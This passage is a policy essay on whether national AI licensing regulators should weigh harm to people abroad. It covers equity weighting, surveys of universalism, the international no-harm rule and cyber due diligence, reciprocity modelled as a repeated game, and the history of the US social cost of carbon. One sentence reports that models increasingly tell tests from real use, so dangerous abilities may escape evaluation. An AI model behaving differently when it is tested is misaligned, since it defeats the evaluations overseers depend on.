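Another objection, illustrated by the earlier example of a medical chatbot in India, is that a global regulator might override users' own judgement of risk. Suppose such a chatbot is worth $30 a year to each user in the poorer country, but its mistakes raise each user's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. At the local VSL of $1.42 million, that risk costs a user $14.20, so someone who understood the risk would still want the chatbot. An American official who valued every death at $14.2 million would put the cost at $142 and refuse the licence.

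The official wrongly adjusts the value of the deaths but not of the benefits. If the official adjusted both, with η equal to 1, the user's $30 gain would count as $300, more than $142, and the official would agree with the user. Legal Planet's *Whose interests count and how much* (2022) suggests that a single value for all deaths may have much the same effect as equity weighting. That is true of the deaths, but not of a product that brings poor people benefits as well as risks.

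Equity weights resolve much of the objection, but not all of it. Two countries with the same income may still disagree about how much risk to accept for better medical care. In such cases, Viscusi and Schoonover's advice to use local preferences makes sense, provided that users know about the danger and bear it themselves.

### How much the standard asks of one country

The United States would give up $7 billion, or roughly $20 per resident, by refusing the coding model. Singer would not consider that a large sacrifice to spare other people a bigger loss. But a country that applied the global standard to every licence might have to make many such sacrifices while its rivals made none.

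Viscusi and Schoonover say that efficient control of climate change requires governments to count benefits to other countries in full, even though they think it would be impractical for the United States to give foreign residents the same weight as its own when it makes policy. They consider it impractical because the United States does not let foreign countries design its domestic policies.

Equity weights make the standard far more demanding. With η at 1.4, a regulator would refuse a model that brought Americans $20 billion if it cost people in the poorer country $1 billion, because that loss would count as about $25 billion. Licensing the model and paying the victims $1 billion would be much better for everyone. The standard therefore works best when the regulator can arrange compensation, since otherwise the United States has to give up the whole $20 billion.

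The same weights could also turn a licensing agency into an aid agency. If a dollar counts 25 times as much in the poorer country, the regulator should want the developer to give most of its profit away there, even if its model harms nobody. Few people want an AI regulator to do that. A supporter can reply that Congress could limit the agency to approving or refusing models and leave aid to other agencies. But this limit needs a justification, and the natural one is that a government is more responsible for harm it permits than for poverty it fails to relieve. The principle that everyone's welfare counts equally doesn't include that distinction.

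### Whether voters would accept it

In a 1981 book, Singer wrote that people were beginning to recognise "that our obligations extend to all human beings". *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) quotes this line at the start and measures how far people favour their compatriots. The study used the 2020 Gallup World Poll to survey about 64,000 people in 60 countries, mostly by telephone. Interviewers asked respondents to divide a hypothetical $1,000, or its local equivalent, between a random compatriot and a random person from anywhere in the world. The two recipients had the same standard of living, and respondents could not keep any of the money.

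On average across countries, the foreigner got 37.5% and the compatriot got 62.5%. In the simplest version of the researchers' model, these shares are proportional to the weights people give to each person's welfare. A foreigner's welfare would then count 0.6 times as much as a compatriot's, which is closer to equal weight than to none.

The coding model still passes narrowly at a weight of 0.6, since its threshold is 0.7, which corresponds to giving the foreigner about 41% of the money. The average respondent's preferences therefore support neither the national standard nor the global one, and small differences between countries could change the decision.

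Cappelen and colleagues asked half the respondents to do what they thought was morally right. Across all the questions, including ones about family and friends, the instruction reduced the share going to the person closer to the respondent by only 0.6 percentage points. Many people apparently think favouritism is right.

The respondents were much less generous when asked whether their government should focus on helping the poor at home rather than elsewhere. The researchers scored the answers from 1, for the strongest preference for the poor at home, to 4, and even the people who divided the money most evenly averaged below 2. People who would share their own money with a foreigner may still want their government to put its own citizens first. This is the best evidence for the objection, though people who wanted to help both groups could not say so when asked which one to "focus on".

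The money questions were hypothetical, but earlier research by Enke and other co-authors gives reasons to take the answers seriously. In that research, people's hypothetical choices closely matched their choices with real payments. Those who favoured strangers more also gave less to local community groups and more to national or international organisations. But the research covered only the United States.

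Surveys suggest that Americans give foreign welfare a weight well above zero. Dana (2009), in *Valuing Foreign Lives and Civilizations in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, used internet surveys to ask what Americans would pay to prevent the loss of foreign lives and settlements. They placed a substantial value on both, and Dana concluded that agencies could hardly keep assuming that Americans would pay nothing. Dana describes the surveys as a first step, and people may promise more in a survey than they would pay in taxes.

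Singer could accept all these findings and still argue that people ought to care more about foreigners than they do. Majorities have been wrong before about whose suffering matters. But an elected government that adopted the global standard against its voters' wishes might not keep it for long. The evidence also concerns sharing and helping, and neither survey covered whether a company should be allowed to profit from a product that injures people abroad.

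## The case for a duty not to cause serious harm abroad

Someone who would give more money to a compatriot than to a foreigner may still think it wrong to injure the foreigner. Miller and Nagel both hold roughly that a state may favour its own people but may not violate other people's basic rights. This suggests a third position for a licensing regulator, which may favour its own people when it distributes benefits but may not approve serious harm to anyone else. An American regulator could let American hospitals use a new model first, and need not consider whether Kenyan hospitals ever get it. But it could not approve a model if it expected criminals to shut down Kenyan hospitals with it.

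### What a state may do only to its own people

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, points out that the law sometimes protects foreigners more than citizens. A government may dam a river and leave its own people downstream short of water, but not if the people downstream are in another country. It may let a factory emit fumes that damage its citizens' property, but not if the fumes drift across the border and do the same damage there.

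Governments can also limit what a company pays its victims at home. When Goodin was writing, American law capped the liability of nuclear operators at $560 million. Goodin argues that if a reactor in Detroit had spread fallout over Canada, international law would not have applied the cap to the Canadians' losses.

One explanation is that a country works like a mutual-benefit society, whose members accept some burdens in return for the benefits of belonging. People who live near a factory also use the roads and schools that its taxes pay for. Foreigners get none of these benefits, so the country may not impose its burdens on them. On this reasoning, an American regulator could expose Americans to some risk from AI for the sake of the country's prosperity, but not Mexican taxpayers, who have no such bargain with the United States.

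Goodin thinks this explanation fails, because a true mutual-benefit society would expel severely disabled people and admit every foreign worker who contributed to it. He argues instead that everyone has duties to everyone else, and that governments divide up the work, much as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor. If a clerical error leaves a patient off every doctor's list, all the doctors are responsible. Likewise, people whose government is unable or unwilling to protect them become the responsibility of all states together. On this view, if Somalia's government plainly can't protect the country's computer networks, a licensing country could not excuse itself by saying that Somalia's government should do so.

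Goodin uses the law only as a rough guide to settled moral principles. The examples show that governments have long accepted stricter limits on harming foreigners. This is some evidence that the duty is workable, but it does not prove that the duty is right.

### The no-harm rule

The Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada, which ended in 1941, concerned fumes from a Canadian smelter that had damaged land in the state of Washington. The tribunal ruled that the smelter must stop causing damage there and that Canada had to ensure this, even though a private company owned the plant. The smelter stayed open under limits on its emissions.

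The case became the best-known source of the no-harm rule, which requires a state to take reasonable care to prevent significant harm from its territory to other states. The International Court of Justice applied a related principle in 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. It held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights, and that Albania should have warned the ships.

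The fullest statement of the rule is the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers that drafts and clarifies international law. The articles cover lawful activities that risk significant harm abroad, where "significant" means more than detectable but not necessarily serious. The UN General Assembly only "took note" of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and the Commission lists no treaty based on them. They bind states only where they restate existing duties.

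The International Court of Justice applied such duties in its 2010 Pulp Mills judgment. Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina. The court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform Argentina before authorising them. But it also found that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution, so the mill that had opened could keep running. The court held that general international law requires an environmental assessment when an industrial project may do significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource.

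In July 2025 the same court gave a non-binding advisory opinion on climate change. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, quotes the court as holding that the duty of prevention is "not confined to instances of direct cross-border harm". The duty therefore extends to damage that reaches everyone through the atmosphere.

### Care, not a guarantee

The no-harm rule is a due diligence standard. It governs a state's conduct rather than the outcome, so a state can obey it and still be the source of a disaster. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government accepted responsibility because it had failed to regulate the industry properly. If its regulation had been adequate, the same pollution would not have put it in breach.

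States must take more care when an activity is more dangerous. The International Law Commission expects much stricter rules and enforcement for "ultrahazardous" activities, which rarely go wrong but are catastrophic when they do. It also expects more from rich countries with capable governments, so the United States and China would have little excuse for a careless review of a frontier model.

A government cannot escape the duty by having weak laws. In the American Civil War, the Confederacy used a British-built ship, the *Alabama*, to attack American merchant vessels. Britain later argued before an arbitration tribunal that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that this overlooked a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a government could not excuse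 its failure to act by saying it had no licensing law.

A government cannot plead ignorance of a danger that a properly informed observer would have seen. This standard is hard to apply to AI. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A regulator that missed such an ability despite running good tests would probably have met its duty, but it might not have if it relied on tests it knew were easy to fool.

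### Applying the duty to a model licence

The 2001 articles set out a procedure that a licensing agency could follow with few changes. Article 6 requires a state to authorise a hazardous activity before it begins and before any major change to it, so the country would first need a law that makes permission compulsory. Publishing a frontier model's weights would probably count as a major change. The voluntary American framework of August 2026 would not satisfy Article 6, because developers can decline to take part.

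The regulator would then assess the possible harm to people and property in other countries, considering likelihood and severity together. Both a small chance of disaster and a high chance of lesser but still significant harm would count. The developer could run the tests, but the government would have to appoint somebody to evaluate them and accept responsibility for the conclusions. For the hypothetical coding model, the assessment would cover how much the model helps thieves and which countries' networks they would probably attack.

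If the assessment found a significant risk, the regulator would have to tell the countries likely to suffer, send them the supporting technical information and wait up to six months for their replies, far longer than the 30 days the American order of June 2026 allows. A government may hold back information vital to national security, so the National Security Agency could keep its classified hacking test secret. The government would still have to provide as much as it could, such as a general description of the danger and the kind of harm to expect.

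The affected countries could then ask for talks about precautions. If the talks failed, the licensing country could still go ahead, but it would have to take the affected countries' interests into account. Article 10 lists what the two sides should weigh, including the activity's benefits to the licensing country, the possible harm abroad, the cost of precautions and whether a safer activity would achieve the same result. It also lists the standards that the affected country applies at home, so a country that lets its own developers release equally dangerous models would be in a weak position to complain.

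This balancing makes the legal rule less strict than the moral one. Delegates at the UN questioned whether it diluted the duty of due diligence, and the International Law Commission's rapporteur answered that it did not, according to a Commission record. In practice, the balancing might weaken the duty, because a government that expects large benefits at home can nearly always argue that they justify some harm abroad.

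The articles do not say exactly when a regulator must refuse a licence. A regulator that accepted the moral duty would refuse one if it could still foresee serious harm abroad after imposing every reasonable condition. It would also have to be more cautious about letting developers publish a model's weights than about letting them offer the model online. The articles assume that a state can suspend or end an activity that turns out badly, but nobody can recall published weights.

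### How the duty differs from adding up welfare

Let *K_j* be the serious harm that people in country *j* can still expect after all reasonable precautions, and let *T* be the most that the duty allows. In its simplest form, a regulator that puts its own country first but accepts the duty approves a release if

W_h > 0 and K_j ≤ T for every other country *j*

where *W_h* is the net gain to the licensing country. Benefits to foreigners do not appear in the rule. The order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June 2026 would therefore not have broken the duty, although it might well have failed the global welfare standard.

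The duty can forbid a release that would benefit the world overall. Suppose a research model would bring the world $30 billion in benefits, mostly through cheaper batteries. Criminals would also use it to attack hospitals in one small country, and the regulator expects 300 deaths that no licence condition would prevent. Even at the American value of $14.2 million per death, the loss is about $4.3 billion, which leaves a net global gain of about $25.7 billion. The global standard therefore favours release, but the duty forbids it if *T* is lower than 300 deaths.

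Refusing the licence is harder to defend if the benefits include lives. If cheap batteries kept clinics running and saved 2,000 people in other countries, refusal would leave 1,700 more people dead than granting the licence. A supporter of the duty has to argue that permitting 300 people to be killed is worse than failing to save 2,000. Many people accept a similar claim in medicine, that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. But the comparison is not very close, because a regulator who approves a battery-research model does not intend anyone's death or use the victims as a means of helping others.

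The duty also cannot sensibly forbid every foreseeable death. Cars and mobile phones contribute to deaths in every country that imports them, and any AI model with hundreds of millions of users will too. The threshold *T* therefore has to be above zero, but neither Goodin nor the 2001 articles give a number.

A regulator can also satisfy this duty while ignoring many small harms that add up to a large loss. Suppose a chatbot steers 500 million people abroad into purchases they regret, and each loses $20 on average. Nobody suffers serious harm, but together they lose $10 billion. If the regulator applies the threshold to each person, none of the loss counts. If it applies the threshold to each country, the result depends on where the users live. A loss of $10 billion in one country would be significant, but $100 million in each of a hundred countries might not be. Under the global standard,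 the regulator counts the full $10 billion wherever the users live.

The climate opinion helps only a little here, because carbon emissions from many small sources combine to do serious damage to particular people, whereas the chatbot is a single source that does a little damage to each of a great many people.

Luo (2026), in *From Compute to Coercion*, argues that AI-assisted influence campaigns, cyber operations and surveillance may each stay below the level that international law clearly prohibits, but together can limit another state's choices. Luo proposes that states meet their duty of due diligence by regulating the companies that supply computing power, since these can identify customers, keep records and cut off access. The measures would depend on how severe and likely the harm is and how much control the company has. The duty would then cover some cumulative harm, though Luo is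 concerned with pressure on states rather than small losses to consumers.

The duty also makes a regulator responsible for the harm it permits, even if a Chinese model would do the same harm anyway. Refusing a licence for this reason may not help the victims, but under the duty two licensing countries could not each use the other's approval as an excuse.

### Whether the rule covers harm done through software

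The 2001 articles apply only to harm that comes from an activity's "physical consequences". Fraud, political manipulation and the theft of the Mexican tax records have no such link to the model. An attack that poisons a city's water does physical damage, but the articles may not cover it either. The Commission explains in its commentary that the articles do not cover the use of stockpiled weapons in war, because stockpiling does not in itself lead to that use. They do cover an accidental explosion at the depot, because the danger comes from the stored material itself.

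A model that criminals use to attack a water plant resembles the weapons used in war, while an AI agent that attacks the plant without instructions is more like the explosion. Even in the second case, the articles require the activity itself to have a physical quality, and a government lawyer could reasonably object that running software has none.

The Commission adopted this limit to keep its subject manageable, and particularly to exclude the effects of monetary and socio-economic policy. It did not decide that states may freely permit other kinds of harm. Those who want to extend the duty to AI therefore rely on broader principles, such as the one in the Corfu Channel case.

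#### What states have said about cyberspace

Governments have argued for years over whether due diligence binds them online. *Due diligence*, part of an online guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, reports that Israel, New Zealand, Britain and Canada have described it as a voluntary norm. It lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands among the states that accept a binding duty, but not the United States, which is home to many frontier developers. Völkerrechtsblog's *Divergent Digital Futures* reports that the European Union and the African Union have also endorsed the duty.

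Even states that accept the duty may not have accepted much responsibility for AI licences. They agree to act when they know, or should know, that someone is using their territory to wrong another state. If a thief in Europe attacks Mexico with a model running in a Virginia data centre, part of the attack takes place on American territory, but none of it does if the thief downloads the model and runs it at home. The duty states have accepted for cyberspace is therefore weakest for open models, which are the hardest to control after release. A regulator also decides before any attack, when it may know that a model is useful to thieves but not who will use it or against whom.

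#### Supporters and doubters

*Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article from the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues for extending the duty to AI agents. It says states "arguably" have to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents on their territory. The duty would cover harm to foreign governments, companies and individuals, whether an agent malfunctions or somebody misuses it. But the article concedes that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and that an agent's actions may be hard to predict.

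Kenny (2023), the main doubter, argues in *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law* that due diligence always belongs to a specific rule, such as the one on environmental damage, and that lawyers cannot use it to create duties for every kind of activity. The International Court of Justice's record gives this view some support, since all its judgments on the harm-prevention rule have concerned cross-border environmental effects. On Kenny's view, states would have to agree on a rule about AI before due diligence could determine how carefully they must follow it.

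In *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, Coco and de Souza Dias find a patchwork of protective obligations in existing law, rather than one general duty or none. If they are right, whether regulators have a legal duty to prevent AI harms abroad will depend on the kind of harm. A regulator might have a duty to prevent deaths but not fraud.

The International Law Commission is now considering the question. It took up due diligence as a general topic in 2025, and its rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, acknowledged a lack of clarity in her first report in 2026, according to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. According to the announcement of a lecture by Ridings on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, either the climate opinion opened the way to a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests,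 or due diligence remains a standard attached to particular rules. For now, a regulator who refused a licence because of fraud abroad would have a good moral argument, but it is uncertain whether the law would support the refusal.

#### The right to life

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue for a duty to regulate AI on different grounds. They claim that the precautionary principle, under which governments should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing grave or irreversible harm, is a general principle of international law. They combine it with the human right to life, which in their view requires states to protect people from private companies as well as from officials. An advantage of this approach is that existing human-rights courts and committees can hear complaints.

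Critics of precaution object that its supporters ignore the benefits of the technology they want to hold back. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That reply is reasonable for human extinction, the risk they address, but even a regulator that weighs only domestic welfare has a strong reason to prevent extinction. Their argument gives much weaker support for protecting foreigners whose bank accounts or hospitals are at risk.

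### Users who accept the risk and criminals who cause the harm

A developer could object that many foreign victims chose to use the model. A regulator who approves a medical chatbot has not wronged a patient in India who uses it knowing that it makes mistakes. But this objection does not apply when users overlook a risk, when the developer hides it, or when the harm falls on people who never use the model.

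A government can accept some risks for its people too, and under the 2001 articles the two states should look for precautions that both find acceptable. Goodin's argument suggests an exception for governments that cannot or will not protect their people, because such a government's agreement is weak evidence of what its people would accept.

The harder objection is that a criminal, not the regulator, does most of the damage. Miller's distinction between violating foreigners' rights and failing to protect them gives this objection some force, as does the Commission's example of the weapons stockpile. The older cases count against it. British shipbuilders did not attack American merchant vessels, but Britain still had to answer for letting the *Alabama* leave port. The tribunal held Britain responsible for its lack of care, under rules the two countries had agreed for neutral states, rather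 than treating the Confederates' attacks as Britain's own.

A criminal's choice therefore doesn't necessarily free the regulator from responsibility, but it does limit that responsibility. How far depends largely on how specific the warning was. Fraudsters use email and spreadsheets, but few people would say that a government wrongs their victims by permitting the software. A regulator would be in much the same position as Britain, however, if its own tests showed that a model could break into hospital networks and it approved the model without asking for safeguards.

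## Whether counting foreign harm leads other countries to do the same

A regulator who accepts no duty to foreigners may still have a selfish reason to count harm to them. If American officials count the harm that American models do in China, Chinese officials may count the harm that Chinese models do in the United States. This is the argument from reciprocity, in which one country counts harm to another because the other does the same, or to encourage it to do so.

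### The argument as a repeated game

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide every year whether to license a new coding model. As in the earlier hypothetical, each model brings the licensing country $7 billion and costs foreigners $10 billion, but here the whole foreign loss falls on the other country. A country that counts foreign harm refuses the licence, and a country that ignores it approves. The table shows one year's results in billions of dollars, with A's result first.

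| | B counts foreign harm | B ignores foreign harm |
|---|---|---|
| **A counts foreign harm** | 0, 0 | −10, +7 |
| **A ignores foreign harm** | +7, −10 | −3, −3 |

A and B are each $7 billion better off ignoring foreign harm, whatever the other does. In a single year, this is what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which both will ignore foreign harm and lose $3 billion each, although both would have done better if both had counted it.

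Repetition can change the outcome, because each country can make its conduct depend on what the other did before. Suppose A counts foreign harm for as long as B does, and stops for good if B stops. If B breaks the arrangement, it gains $7 billion that year and loses $3 billion in every later year. Let δ be what a dollar next year is worth to B today, multiplied by the chance that the arrangement would otherwise last another year. B keeps to the arrangement if

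7 ≤ 3δ/(1 − δ)

which means that δ must be at least 0.7. If B values next year's dollar at 95 cents and sees a one in four chance each year that the arrangement will collapse anyway, δ is about 0.71, which is barely enough.

An official who cared about foreigners for their own sake would also refuse the coding model at a weight of 0.7. The two thresholds match because, in this game, B suffers the same harm a year after inflicting it on A.

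The threat works only if A can see what B is doing. If A needs three years to discover that B has been ignoring foreign harm, B gains $7 billion a year for three years before A responds, and δ has to be at least 0.89.

Each country also has to suffer enough harm from the other to gain from cooperating. If B's model cost A only $5 billion, A would come out $2 billion ahead when both countries ignored foreign harm, so A would have no reason to cooperate. Adler, Andreana and de Jong (2026), in *Competing firms, competing regulators*, find a similar problem in a simulation of emission charges on airlines. Total welfare is highest when one regulator sets a separate charge for each region, but North America would do better if each region set its own charge. Keeping North America in the arrangement would take side payments of roughly €7 billion to €10 billion a year.

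The threat of retaliation is weaker when many countries are involved. Suppose twenty-one countries license similar models, and each model's $10 billion of foreign harm falls equally on the other twenty. A country that retaliates alone costs the offender only $500 million a year, while the offender gains $7 billion. At least fifteen would have to retaliate together to outweigh that gain.

### American carbon rules

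The longest-running test of the argument is American climate regulation. The social cost of carbon is the money value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, including lost harvests, flooded property and illness. An agency multiplies it by the number of tonnes a rule would prevent and counts the result as a benefit. A rule that costs $200 million and prevents 10 million tonnes is worth adopting if the social cost of carbon is $40 a tonne, because the benefit is $400 million, but not if it is $4, because the benefit is only $40 million.

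The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) favoured domestic effects in its 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, but agencies at first avoided choosing between domestic and global damage by putting no value on carbon. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled in a fuel economy case that the value was "certainly not zero", and agencies then produced very different estimates. *Think Global* (Howard and Schwartz, 2017) reports that in 2008 the EPA put worldwide damage at $40 or $68 a tonne and American damage at $1 or $4, depending on the discount rate. In 2009 the highway safety agency used $33 for the world and $2 for the United States.

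The Obama administration set up a working group of agencies that year to agree on one set of figures. The group chose to count worldwide damage, partly because the United States was asking other countries to cut their emissions too. It put the American share of that damage at 7% to 23% but called this range "approximate, provisional, and highly speculative".

President Trump disbanded the group in 2017 and told agencies to follow the 2003 circular. The EPA then counted only damage in the United States. President Biden brought back the group and its worldwide figures in 2021, and the EPA raised them in 2023. The table's figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The worldwide figures are for emissions in 2030. The 2010 figure is in 2007 dollars, the 2019 figures are in 2016 dollars, and the rest are in 2020 dollars.

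| Estimate | Damage counted | Discount rate | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group, 2010 | World | 2.5% | 50 |
| EPA, 2019 | United States | 3% | 8 |
| EPA, 2019 | United States | 7% | 1 |
| Working group, 2021 | World | 2.5% | 89 |
| EPA, 2023 | World | 2.5% | 140 |
| EPA, 2023 | World | 1.5% | 380 |

Excluding foreign harm explains only part of the gap between the Trump and Biden figures. At a 3% discount rate and in 2016 dollars, the working group's worldwide figure was $49 for emissions in 2020 and $59 for emissions in 2030. Excluding foreign harm therefore cut the estimate to roughly a sixth or a seventh, and raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% cut it by a further factor of eight. The rise from $89 to $140 at the same discount rate came from newer research. All these figures may be too low. Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* reports that a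 2026 review of climate science put the damage at up to four times earlier estimates.

Counting worldwide rather than domestic damage could change an agency's decision. In 2015 the US Forest Service had to consider the climate costs of opening federal land in Colorado to new coal mines. Its draft analysis found that the plan was acceptable, or at least neutral, if only damage to Americans counted, but that doing nothing might be better if worldwide damage counted. The draft recommended going ahead. The final version in 2016 dropped the domestic estimate but still recommended approval, because the Forest Service had lowered its forecast of the emissions.

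#### The 2023 revision and the 2025 reversal

OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) brought the reciprocity argument into official guidance. OMB still expected an agency's main analysis to focus on Americans in many circumstances, but it listed several situations in which agencies could include effects on foreigners. For example, an agency regulating an externality could count its worldwide effects if doing so might lead other countries "to follow suit". An agency that counted benefits to foreigners generally had to count foreigners' compliance costs too.

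In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group again and restored the 2003 circular for carbon estimates. In May, the White House's acting regulatory chief told agencies to consider only domestic effects unless the law required more, and not to put a money value on emissions because the uncertainties were too great (Clark, 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*). The guidance replaced a Biden-era figure of $190 a tonne, according to Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*.

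Clark allowed that the law might still require a money value in a few cases, and those estimates must follow the 2003 circular. In all other cases the policy goes beyond the national welfare standard, since it leaves harm to Americans out of the calculations too. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) supports updating the guidance, with some caveats. Cordes was one of eight experts who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB.

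### Domestic duty or global duty

Fraas and six co-authors, including Gayer and Viscusi, objected to the worldwide figure in a 2016 letter to *Science* called "Social Cost of Carbon: Domestic Duty". They argued that the government should judge American carbon rules by their benefits to Americans. Gayer and Viscusi had called international reciprocity "elusive" in their own paper. In 2009, the highway safety agency kept a domestic estimate partly because it assumed other countries would not match ambitious American cuts.

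Guivarch and colleagues (2016), in *Social cost of carbon: Global duty*, replied that climate change is a special case, because a tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it is emitted. That explains why Americans should want other countries to cut their emissions, but not why other countries would do so because an American agency used a higher social cost of carbon.

Howard and Schwartz estimate that foreign climate policies had already saved the United States between $60 billion and $231 billion over five years, and could save it more than $2 trillion over the following fifteen. They argue that the United States can encourage such policies by acting first, by matching what others do, or by forming a small group of countries that others later join. They also cite experiments in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with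 nothing. People often reject offers below 20% of the sum, which suggests that governments may also reject deals they think are unfair.

The trillions of dollars are what Americans gain from foreign emissions cuts, whatever caused those cuts. Howard and Schwartz also concede that economists disagree about which game best describes climate negotiations. Their case is strongest as a description of strategy. Michael Greenstone, a former chief economist of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, said that the United States had spent 15 to 20 years telling other countries to go first, and that this was not working. He added that the United States would probably change its position if it learned that China would never cut its emissions.

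#### When a larger figure pays

Kotchen (2018), in *Which Social Cost of Carbon?*, works out when a country gains by using more than its domestic value. Let *a* be the damage that a tonne does to the country itself, and let *g* be the number of tonnes that other countries will cut for each tonne it cuts. A selfish country should then value a tonne at

a(1 + g)

since each tonne cut at home brings *g* more tonnes of cuts abroad. If it expects no response, *g* is 0 and it should use the domestic value.

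Kotchen puts the American share of a $40 worldwide cost at $4.24. To justify using the full $40, the United States would have to expect other countries to cut about 8.4 tonnes for every tonne it cut. If it expected them to cut two tonnes, the right figure would be about $12.70. Reciprocity alone therefore supports a figure above the domestic one, but not necessarily the worldwide one. Fraas and his co-authors could accept this and keep their principle, because the extra dollars still measure benefits to Americans.

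The research firm Rhodium Group tried to measure the ratio by comparing national climate commitments. It found that other countries had pledged to cut 6.1 to 6.8 tonnes for each tonne the United States pledged. With Kotchen's $4.24, that gives a figure of $30 to $33. But the calculation treats every foreign pledge as a response to the American one. If only a tenth of the foreign cuts were a response, the figure would be about $7.

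Kotchen also models the choice as a repeated game and finds that countries can sustain the worldwide value if they care enough about the future and all of them gain from it. In a simulation, moving from domestic values to the worldwide value cuts emissions by 22%, but China, South Africa and a region labelled Eurasia are worse off, so other countries would have to compensate them.

Even countries that want to cooperate would disagree about how much. If every country had to use the same figure and the true worldwide damage were $40, Eurasia would prefer $13 and India $91. India's figure is high because it would gain a great deal from other countries' cuts. $21 is the highest figure that every country would prefer to going its own way.

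### What the courts allowed

American courts have ruled on the worldwide figure without settling whether it is the right one. In *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016), makers of commercial refrigerators challenged new efficiency standards. They argued that the law behind the standards authorised only a national analysis, so the department could not set worldwide climate benefits against American costs. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that the department had acted reasonably. (Howard and Schwartz work for an institute that filed a brief in the case defending the worldwide figure.)

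In *California v. Bernhardt* (2020), a federal district court in California reviewed a switch from a global to a domestic estimate of methane's damage. The Interior Department had used the domestic estimate to justify repealing most of a rule limiting methane leaks from oil and gas wells on public land. The court found this arbitrary because the estimate ignored damage outside the United States and did not reflect the best available science.

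Both cases were about whether an agency had reasoned properly under its own law, and neither court held that foreigners have a right to have their losses counted. An AI regulator could probably defend counting harm abroad on the same basis as the Energy Department, if its statute allowed this and it explained its reasons. Clark's memo shows how an administration can resist such rulings. Clark wrote that the White House knew of no Supreme Court decision requiring agencies to quantify emissions, and told agencies bound by an appeals court ruling that does require it to ask the Justice Department about their options for not following it.

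### Whether other governments followed

Many governments now count climate damage outside their borders. Kotchen lists the European Commission and thirteen countries besides the United States, most of them European. If American practice had led them to do so, this would be good evidence for reciprocity.

In most cases, counting foreign harm probably did not lead other countries to do the same. Howard and Schwartz report that Sweden, Germany, Britain, Norway and the European Union developed or adopted their figures independently. The British government had published a study of how to use such estimates by 2005, four years before the American working group first met, so if either country followed the other, the United States followed Britain.

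Canada is the best example of a country that followed. It had long relied on the American group's work, and in March 2016 the two governments announced that they would use similar values. Mexico joined them that summer in promising to align methods. The International Monetary Fund also based its estimate on the American one. These cases show that others can borrow an official American figure instead of doing the research themselves, but not that Canada would have ignored harm to Americans if the United States had ignored harm to Canadians.

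China and India matter more, because Greenstone named both when explaining the strategy. In 2017, Howard and Schwartz found that carbon prices in China, India and most of Japan were arguably no higher than each country's own share of the damage. President Obama said China had become serious about its emissions only because it saw the United States acting. That may be partly true, but he was defending his own policy. China could also see American power-plant rules and emissions pledges, which would have mattered far more to China than a figure in an agency's cost-benefit analysis.

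If other countries' policies depended on American practice, they should have weakened after the United States reversed course in 2025. Howard and Schwartz had warned in 2017 that going back to counting only domestic climate damage could put foreign emissions cuts at risk. There is little sign of such weakening in the two carbon markets that S&P Global's *ET Highlights* (2026) describes. The price of an EU emissions allowance rose steadily from March 2026 and reached €86.45 a tonne on 23 October. India was checking companies' emissions before opening a market in carbon credits, possibly in early 2027.

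These tests are weak because an allowance price depends on supply and demand as well as on policy, and governments may take years to react or may be waiting for the next American president. But so far the evidence suggests that these governments had their own reasons for acting. Americans benefit from the foreign cuts anyway, which weakens the claim that the United States has to count foreign harm to get them.

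### How far the lesson carries to AI

Every country that cuts its carbon emissions helps Americans, whether it means to or not. AI safeguards don't necessarily help people in every country, because the harm depends on the language, who has access and the target. A filter that stops a model from writing fraudulent messages in English may miss them in Swahili. A developer that tests its model against American banking software may learn nothing about the systems that Kenyan banks use. An American regulator could therefore protect Germans and neglect Kenyans, which it could not do by cutting emissions.

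This makes retaliation easier to aim, because a country whose people suffered from another's models could withdraw its protection from that country alone. But doing so would mean knowingly letting criminals attack the other country's hospitals and banks. A government that accepted a duty not to cause serious harm abroad would have to threaten something else, such as restricting access to its models.

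The small number of licensing countries also makes reciprocity easier. Most frontier models come from the United States and China, so the situation is closer to the two-country table than to climate talks, in which 187 countries had submitted plans by early 2017. Developers release new models several times a year, so the two governments have frequent chances to respond to each other. This advantage disappears if either government believes the next few models will give it a lasting lead, because it then has little reason to care about later rounds.

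A bigger problem is that a Chinese official could not tell whether American reviewers had considered victims in China, because the American AI review framework is unpublished and its hacking test is classified. By contrast, anyone can read an agency's published estimate of carbon damage, and other countries can check American emissions. Attacks themselves are poor evidence of what reviewers considered, since it may take a long time to establish which model the attackers used. The United States could make its approach easier to check by publishing an estimate of foreign harm with each decision.

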